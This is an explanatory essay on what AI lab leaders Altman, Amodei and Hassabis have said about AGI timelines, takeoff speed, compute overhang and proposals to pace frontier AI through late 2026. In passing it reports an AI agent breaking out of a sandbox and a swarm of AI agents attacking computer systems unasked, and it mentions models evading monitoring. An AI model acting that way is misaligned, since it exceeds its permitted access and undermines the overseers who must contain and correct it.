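# What AI lab leaders have said about the pace and timing of superintelligence

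## The terms of the question and Altman's case for short timelines with a slow takeoff

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have done much to shape the public discussion of when AI will surpass people. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and several colleagues founded it after leaving OpenAI. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. All three have continued to build a technology they have warned could be dangerous.

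Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. Neither has an agreed test, and each leader defines them somewhat differently, so their predicted dates are not directly comparable.

Researchers call a forecast of when such systems will arrive a "timeline", and a short timeline means they will arrive soon. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. The speed of takeoff doesn't have to match the length of the timeline. AGI might arrive in 2028, and building something much smarter might then take ten more years of hard research. Or AGI might arrive in 2050 and lead to superintelligence within weeks, because by then the world would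 have enough computers to run millions of copies, all working on better AI. The main reason anyone expects a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors.

Whether sooner or later would be better depends on both answers, and Altman gave an early view of it.

### The essay of February 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, posted on February 24, 2023, Altman described how OpenAI planned to approach AGI. He did not predict a date, writing that AGI could come soon or far in the future and that takeoff could be slow or fast. Of the four possible combinations, he said that "many of us" at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff was the safest. He explained the reasons only briefly.

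Altman expected coordination to be easier if AGI came soon. He did not say why, though only a handful of companies were near the frontier in early 2023. He also expected a smaller compute overhang, meaning a smaller stock of existing chips that a new method could use at once. A slower takeoff would leave more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and for society to adapt. Having more time to learn is a reason to want a slow takeoff but not to want AGI early, so the case for "sooner" rests entirely on coordination and the overhang.

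To illustrate the overhang, suppose each copy of the first AGI needs 1,000 chips. A world with 1 million chips can run 1,000 copies on the first day. If AGI arrives later, when the world has 100 million chips, it can run 100,000. If those copies can do AI research, the later world begins its takeoff with a research staff a hundred times larger, while growth in the earlier world is limited by how fast factories can make more chips. Better software has the same effect as more chips. If each copy needed only 100 chips, the world with 1 million chips could run 10,000 copies.

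The word "overhang" confused some readers. One pointed out that in 2023 the labs were spending far less on computing than they could have, so a very early AGI would leave a lot of room to scale up quickly, which also looks like an overhang. Altman's claim works only if the term covers existing chips but not chips that labs could soon buy.

In two other passages of the essay, which got less attention and matter more now, Altman wrote that he expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it began slowly, and that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap annual growth in frontier capability.

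### Is time during takeoff worth more?

The fullest defense of Altman's argument came from two people outside OpenAI, neither of them fully persuaded by it. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to state the argument in a form Altman would recognize as his own. They conceded that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, but argued that it was unlikely. In 2023 the frontier labs were few, all Western and mostly willing to admit the risk, and they needed so much computing power that they were easy to spot. Later there might be more labs, including some in China, and some might be less careful.

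An earlier AGI still means fewer years to prepare. Hadshar and Lintz argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of only theorizing about them. Legislators tend to act on what they have already seen, and ordinary people adapt to tools they use.

One commenter on their post guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later. On those numbers, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter estimated that for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it. At that ratio, the three lost months are worth thirty earlier months, so the pause loses more than it gains. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has measured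 the ratio.

A blunter reply in the same thread was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can choose to go faster now, so the proposed policy is to accelerate and hope that takeoff will be slow. The thread also has a rough calculation that favors Altman's position. If alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, it puts humanity's odds of survival at 0% with acceleration and 1% without. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises the odds from 5% to 50%. With the two scenarios weighted equally, the odds average about 25% with acceleration and 3% without. The inputs are made up, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50% figure.

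Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the premise about time more directly. Researchers at the institute, a nonprofit, have long expected a sudden and dangerous takeoff. Soares sent Altman comments on a draft of the essay and liked much of it, including the promise to treat the risks as existential. But he doubted that releasing a series of weaker systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, and he suspected the plan was a rationalization for the enjoyable work of advancing capabilities. He also thought capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that a halt in early 2023 would have left many years of useful safety work to do, such as understanding what goes on inside the models. If he was right, the time before takeoff was valuable too, and Altman was giving it up for little in return. Overall, Soares complained that Altman had reworded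 sentences to make room for other views without changing his mind on the main disagreements.

### The chip-production objection

In February 2024 the press reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely set aside the claim about coordination as "far from obvious" and focused on the overhang. He argued that someone who believes a large stock of chips makes takeoff more dangerous should not be raising money to enlarge it. In the example above, Altman wanted to move the world from 1 million chips towards 100 million.

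Several people on the forum LessWrong defended him. Their best reply was that an overhang consists of idle capacity. If every new chip goes straight into a cluster running the newest AI, developers see the effect of each increase in computing power before the next one, and no chips sit unused until a breakthrough. One defender, who works on AI chips, added that designers now tailor them to particular kinds of neural network, so a very different AI might not run on them at all. Another thought the factories would be built with or without Altman.

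A critic answered with two thought experiments. In the first, a century of technical progress happens overnight, so AGI exists the next day, after a one-day takeoff. In the second, everyone on Earth sleeps for twenty years and then picks up where they left off, and takeoff goes exactly as it would have anyway. So there is no general rule that hurrying slows takeoff or that waiting speeds it up, because the effect depends on which ingredient is scarce. Altman's 2023 sentence implies that chips are the scarce ingredient, and someone who believes that should be willing to hurry almost anything else.

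The argument about idle capacity is partly right. Chips in use are still available to a new model, because operators can load it onto a cluster that is busy running last year's. However, constant use does make each new model less of a jump from the one before. This gives real protection against surprises from more computing power, but very little against a new algorithm that lets each chip do ten times as much.

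Altman has since given a different reason for the spending. In *Our principles*, posted in April 2026, he attributed OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute" to a belief in universal prosperity, meaning that people everywhere should have cheap access to powerful AI (Altman, 2026). He did not mention overhang. OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025 alone, and by the time of the post some readers had concluded that the 2023 argument was merely a justification for what suited the company's finances.

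### Altman's view from 2025 to September 2026

Altman first became less uncertain about dates. In "Reflections", a blog post of January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. Later that month, he said in a Reddit Q&A that he found a fast takeoff more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier. In "The Gentle Singularity", in June 2025, he declared that takeoff had begun. He wrote calmly that people would get used to each marvel as it came, and he described AI's help with AI research as an early, "larval" form of recursive self-improvement.

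OpenAI's position on slowing down shifted more gradually. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), an unsigned post from November, put existing systems closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It also said safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement came closer.

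In India in February 2026, Altman said that takeoff was going faster than he had expected. Two months later, he wrote that he foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a mid-2026 post that they expected research done by AI to become the main factor in the pace of progress, and that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also wrote that they wanted an international body that could slow development.

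On September 7, 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarized Pachocki's position. Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, though it could not solve the problem alone. Two days later, the headline of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reflected the change of tone. That month, Amodei published an essay calling on the labs to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Altman agreed, and also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

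*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to seal it off from other systems, and that OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, both training and testing. OpenAI has said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of a change in priorities than any of the essays, but a company might well have paused after such an accident whatever it thought about takeoff.

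### Limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the labs agree on how far AI may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the reason both to build AI and to limit it is to increase people's power over their own lives. Constantin sets out the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes a limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

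They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

They took their preferred measure from Pachocki (2026): perplexity, or how uncertain a model is when it predicts unfamiliar text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower is better, and researchers often use the logarithm of the score, called the pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, and urged other developers to adopt the measure.

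Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

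Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the loss figure by changing their training in ways that worsen it without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining alone would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

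The objection about reinforcement learning is strong, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list it among four weaknesses that Pachocki had already acknowledged. They add another, which returns to the 2023 concern about overhang. If labs may not train models below a certain perplexity but may keep inventing better algorithms, the unused algorithms accumulate, and capabilities jump when somebody lifts the limit, breaks it or steals the algorithms. They say almost any way of slowing down builds an overhang of some kind, whether of algorithms, chips or finished models that a lab has not released.

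That was roughly Altman's reason for not waiting. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good, and that labs could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually or not at all. They would also restrict research on algorithms. They treat the problem better than the 2023 essay did, because they accept that slowing down builds an overhang and then ask how large it is and who controls its release.

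### The 2023 prediction in the light of 2026

The forecast that short timelines would bring a slower takeoff has done badly. Altman found takeoff quicker than he had expected, and OpenAI's perplexity figures also count against the forecast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the models OpenAI had released since GPT-3.5. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The measurements come from one company's models, tested on a sample of its own code, and a fall in loss is not a takeoff, but a slow takeoff should not produce an acceleration like this. Coordination has not proved easy either. OpenAI now asks for shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

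Altman's defenders can reply that he claimed only that takeoff would be slower from an early start than from a late one, and nobody can observe the late start. Had the same algorithms arrived in 2036, they might have run on far more chips, and the acceleration of 2026 might have been much worse. The defenders can also point out that he predicted a quick final stage and a need to slow down together at critical junctures. On that reading, the September pause and the proposed limits are part of the plan he published in 2023.

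That reply is coherent, but hardly any evidence could count against it. It also defends the argument better than it defends OpenAI, because an early start limits the overhang only while chips stay scarce, and OpenAI spent 2025 contracting for as much computing power as it could get.

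## Amodei on the benefits that delay would forgo, and his later call to slow down

Altman argued for an early AGI on safety grounds. Dario Amodei's writing suggests a different reason to want AGI soon, which is that powerful AI could cure most diseases and people who die before then would miss the cures. It is less clear how far Amodei has made that argument himself, because by September 2026 he was asking the labs to slow down.

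### The predictions of October 2024

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei described what the world might look like if everything went right with AI. He dislikes the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. This is a stricter standard than AGI, since the model has to beat the best experts. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

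He then rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would hardly matter. He argued that once intelligence was plentiful, other things would limit progress, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. Laws, habits and clinical trials also slow progress, sometimes for good reasons, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these limits over the years, for instance by inventing a test on cells to replace one on live animals. Some readers thought he still overrated the limits, and saw no reason why vastly more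 thinking couldn't speed up most of the slow steps.

Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He guessed that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He concluded that a shortage of brainpower was holding back such discoveries and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He was very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

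The evidence for the factor of ten is thin, because researchers who make several big discoveries may be cleverer or may have better laboratories and more money. Amodei is more convincing on clinical trials. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the effect takes a huge study, whereas regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. He forecast that medicine would prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150. He warned that the details would almost certainly be wrong.

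Amodei expected similarly fast progress in neuroscience, including cures for most mental illness. He was less sure about progress against poverty, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way, and he called growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario". He saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy or peace. He offered only a few guesses about how people would earn a living once AI could do everything.

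### Whether the essay argues against delay

Amodei never says in the essay that it would be wrong to delay AI. He sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and measures his timeline from its arrival. He also thinks that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, and gives this as a reason for Anthropic to talk mostly about the risks, which people can change. He is more cautious in a footnote, where he says the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". His one call for speed concerns geopolitics. He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries, so that authoritarian states would not get powerful AI first.

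The argument against delay is an inference, but an easy one. If the cures come five to ten years after powerful AI, building it a year later would delay them by a year.

Amodei came closer to saying so two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years afterwards, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He added that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but in the same sentence he called it reckless to build AI too fast, and the essay as a whole is a plea to slow down.

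Some numbers help to show how the two considerations compare. They are purely an illustration and do not come from Amodei. Suppose that a year's delay costs 20 million lives, about a third of all the deaths in the world in a year, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. Most people get the benefits a year late, but those 20 million never get them. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected number of lives it saves is 8.2 billion times the reduction. It breaks even when

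20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24 percentage points.

A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9.5% would save 41 million lives on average, about twice as many as would be lost by waiting. If it cut the risk only to 9.9%, it would save 8.2 million, fewer than would be lost.

The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay enormously. It also leaves out the harm to people who would live through another year of illness or poverty, which counts against delay. It treats every death alike, whatever the person's age. Most seriously, it assumes that waiting makes AI safer. A year without useful safety work doesn't reduce the risk, and if only the careful labs wait, the risk could go up. Since nobody can measure the chance of extinction to within a quarter of a percentage point, the calculation can't settle whether to delay. But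 it does show that the benefits Amodei described, though large, don't rule out delay.

### From disclosure to a slowdown

By January 2026, Amodei was writing mainly about the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated that powerful AI could be one or two years away, though possibly much further. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Quartz quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether society has the maturity to handle such power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his 2024 essay and reports that he was still optimistic that people would get through. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought lawmakers should start by requiring the labs to disclose how they handle the risks. The same month, he discussed the pace of AI with Hassabis at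 Davos.

In June, Amodei asked for more government action. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He thought even stricter rules might become necessary later.

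*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A swarm of AI agents had also recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

The first reason marks a shift in Amodei's emphasis. In 2024, he had discussed recursive self-improvement only in a footnote, where he said it would probably happen but would matter less than people imagined, because things other than intelligence would limit what a smarter AI could achieve. Those limits slow medicine more than AI research, most of which is done on computers. If he is right about both the limits and his later concern over self-improvement, AI could become dangerous well before laboratory work and trials produce most of the cures.

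Amodei still thought it had made little sense to slow down in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he likened studying alignment in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are a "gold mine" for such research. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to advance alignment. On the illustrative figures above, a two-year delay would mean 40 million more deaths, and would have to cut the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point to make up for them.

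This is close to the claim of Altman's defenders that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. They used that claim to justify hurrying before takeoff, while Amodei uses his to justify slowing down now, and the two positions are consistent. Nate Soares, who in 2023 already saw years of useful safety work to do, would reject the premise. The bacteria comparison also seems too strong. If today's models are a gold mine, researchers would get more out of them with better tools for looking inside a network, and they could have spent 2023 developing those tools on weaker models.

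Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. These embedded evaluators would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
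3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman promised evaluators similar access the same day, as Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, records, and Hassabis endorsed the idea too.

Amodei based his case for the first step partly on a weakness in Anthropic's own safety reports. They run to hundreds of pages, he conceded, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, an academic who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, thought the comparison failed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious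 penalties, and that nothing similar stood behind METR. This was a fair criticism of the plan as it stood in September.

### The proposals of November 30, 2026

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly met it by outlining a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). According to Lifland, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The evaluators' findings would have some force because the government could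 block a release, or even a training run inside a company, that posed an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit, the most original part of the proposal, would make a lab wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to stop short of "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He accepts more ordinary uses, such as having AI write code to filter training data, which labs have relied on for years.

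Under the fifth principle, the government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei was responding to a need that others had noticed. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Leicht still prefers pacing to a pause, because progress might restart in a worse position after a pause.

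Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, a departure from an Anthropic draft bill that leaked earlier in the fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Congress has passed little on AI so far, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, whose leaders favor a bill, take control of both chambers in January 2027. They may still face resistance from the White House.

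Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own, on a smaller scale. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait may grow. The company has also delayed pretraining of its next generation of models, the stage in which they learn from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It has held back general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

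Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned) and improve its alignment. No security incident caused the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

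In the essay where he called for a slower pace, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that it has great benefits, which he had also described in 2024, and that he believes it can be built safely.

### Whether the slowdown is enough

Lifland welcomed most of these measures and estimated how much delay each would cause. In the AI Futures Project's model, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,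 though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later but with better methods.

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, a few months is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The fifth principle would have to make up most of the difference, and Lifland doubts it is the best tool. He would rather cap the computing power labs use for AI research. He argues that assessing a model's risk is still so inexact that officials would end up making contested judgment calls about which models to block.

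Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was harsher about the 14 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 kilometers an hour. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach its most dangerous stage. Waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

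Lifland disagrees more deeply about how much time safety requires. He thinks that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that low risk probably requires an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

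Amodei can point to his third step, which he restates as cooperating with China on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he treats a deal with China as something to pursue alongside domestic rules, while Lifland thinks success depends on it. If Lifland is right about how hard alignment is, domestic rules alone would not allow enough time to solve it. Even on Amodei's more hopeful view, a year or two is a long time for one lab to hold back. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead of its rivals when it most needs a lead to use for alignment research.

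Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei about state laws and about keeping companies liable for harm. He also accepts Amodei's reply to worries about China, that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But he objects to Amodei's underlying optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei's position as the belief that "operational excellence", with a moderate amount of caution, can make the risks acceptable. He thinks this is mostly true of present systems, where good safeguards solve most problems, but that Amodei asserts it for more powerful AI without arguing for it.

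Amodei argues in the essay that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. That establishes that care lowers the risk, but not that care can make it "very small", as he claims and Mowshowitz doubts.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic, by trying to lead, draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but his "race to the top" is the idea that a successful, careful company also pushes others to copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In a footnote, he allows that this works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic could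 raise standards from second place, its case for staying in front is weaker. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't.

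## Hassabis on a slower, CERN-like path if others would agree to it

Demis Hassabis talked about a slower, shared route to AGI well before Amodei called for pacing, but he made it conditional on everyone else agreeing. His model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up in 1954. About two dozen member states fund it, and thousands of scientists from around the world share its particle accelerators and publish their findings. Hassabis would like the best researchers to take the last steps to AGI together in a similar place, testing each step before taking the next. He would also bring in philosophers, economists and social scientists to help decide what the technology is for.

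The comparison has an obvious weakness. No company stood to make a fortune by finding the Higgs boson before CERN did.

### From 2022 to the pause question at Davos

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Yet he refused to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that only the signatories would have stopped and that nobody could have monitored them. He thought a pause might even do harm. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a gifted programmer at home might end up with the computing power of a data center, whereas the leading developers at the time were at least few and knew one another. Altman makes the same overhang argument,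 but Hassabis adds a worry about who gets to use the chips.

In a 2024 podcast, Hassabis said he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years of the work. In February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international because nations would otherwise compete. He added that the world's record on climate "doesn't bode well", and he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate. That April, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that he wanted both a CERN-style research hub and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. By June he was calling international cooperation necessary but "difficult" given current geopolitics, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

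At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, and then described the CERN idea. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

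Hassabis shared a stage with Amodei the same week. According to a machine-made transcript from the World Economic Forum, Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. He agreed that AI was learning to automate coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but said that checking a new chemical compound or a physics prediction may take an experiment. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with a good question or theory, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain.

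Hassabis then said it might be good to go slightly slower than even his own timeline, so that society could get the change right, though this "would require some coordination". Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines," and said he wished they had five to ten years. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, suggested that he could slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

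Minton Beddoes was less hopeful about CERN, which she called "a million years from where we are".

### The path Hassabis would have chosen

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said that with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", where the best minds could criticize one another's ideas and understand each step (transcript in McDowell 2026). AGI would then have arrived later, maybe by ten years. He said the surprising success of language models upset this plan by turning AI into a commercial product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

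He also responded to the worry that delay would lead to deaths. He said people would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have built specialized tools from pieces of the technology along the way. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which about three million researchers use. Under the illustrative figures in the discussion of Amodei, delaying every benefit by ten years would lead to 200 million deaths, and the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points to make up for them. If specialized tools delivered half the benefits on time, a cut of 1.2 points would be enough.

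Nobody knows whether they could deliver half. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists, but most of its expected benefits for patients have yet to arrive. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis runs, split off from DeepMind in 2021 to build on that work. In October 2026 it was still planning its first human trial, which it hoped to start by the end of the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

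Hassabis's own objection to a moratorium also applies to this plan, because chips would keep improving during the extra ten years and people outside the facility could use them. A CERN for AI would have to stay ahead of everyone else or control who got the chips, and CERN itself has never had to do either.

### A game between two labs

Hassabis's position is that he would slow down if the others did. A small example shows when that is enough to produce a slowdown. Lab A and Lab B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below measure how good each result is for a lab, counting both its profits and everyone's safety.

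| What the labs do | If racing alone is worth 5 | If racing alone is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 each | 4 each |
| A races, B slows down | 5 for A, 0 for B | 3 for A, 0 for B |
| B races, A slows down | 0 for A, 5 for B | 0 for A, 3 for B |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

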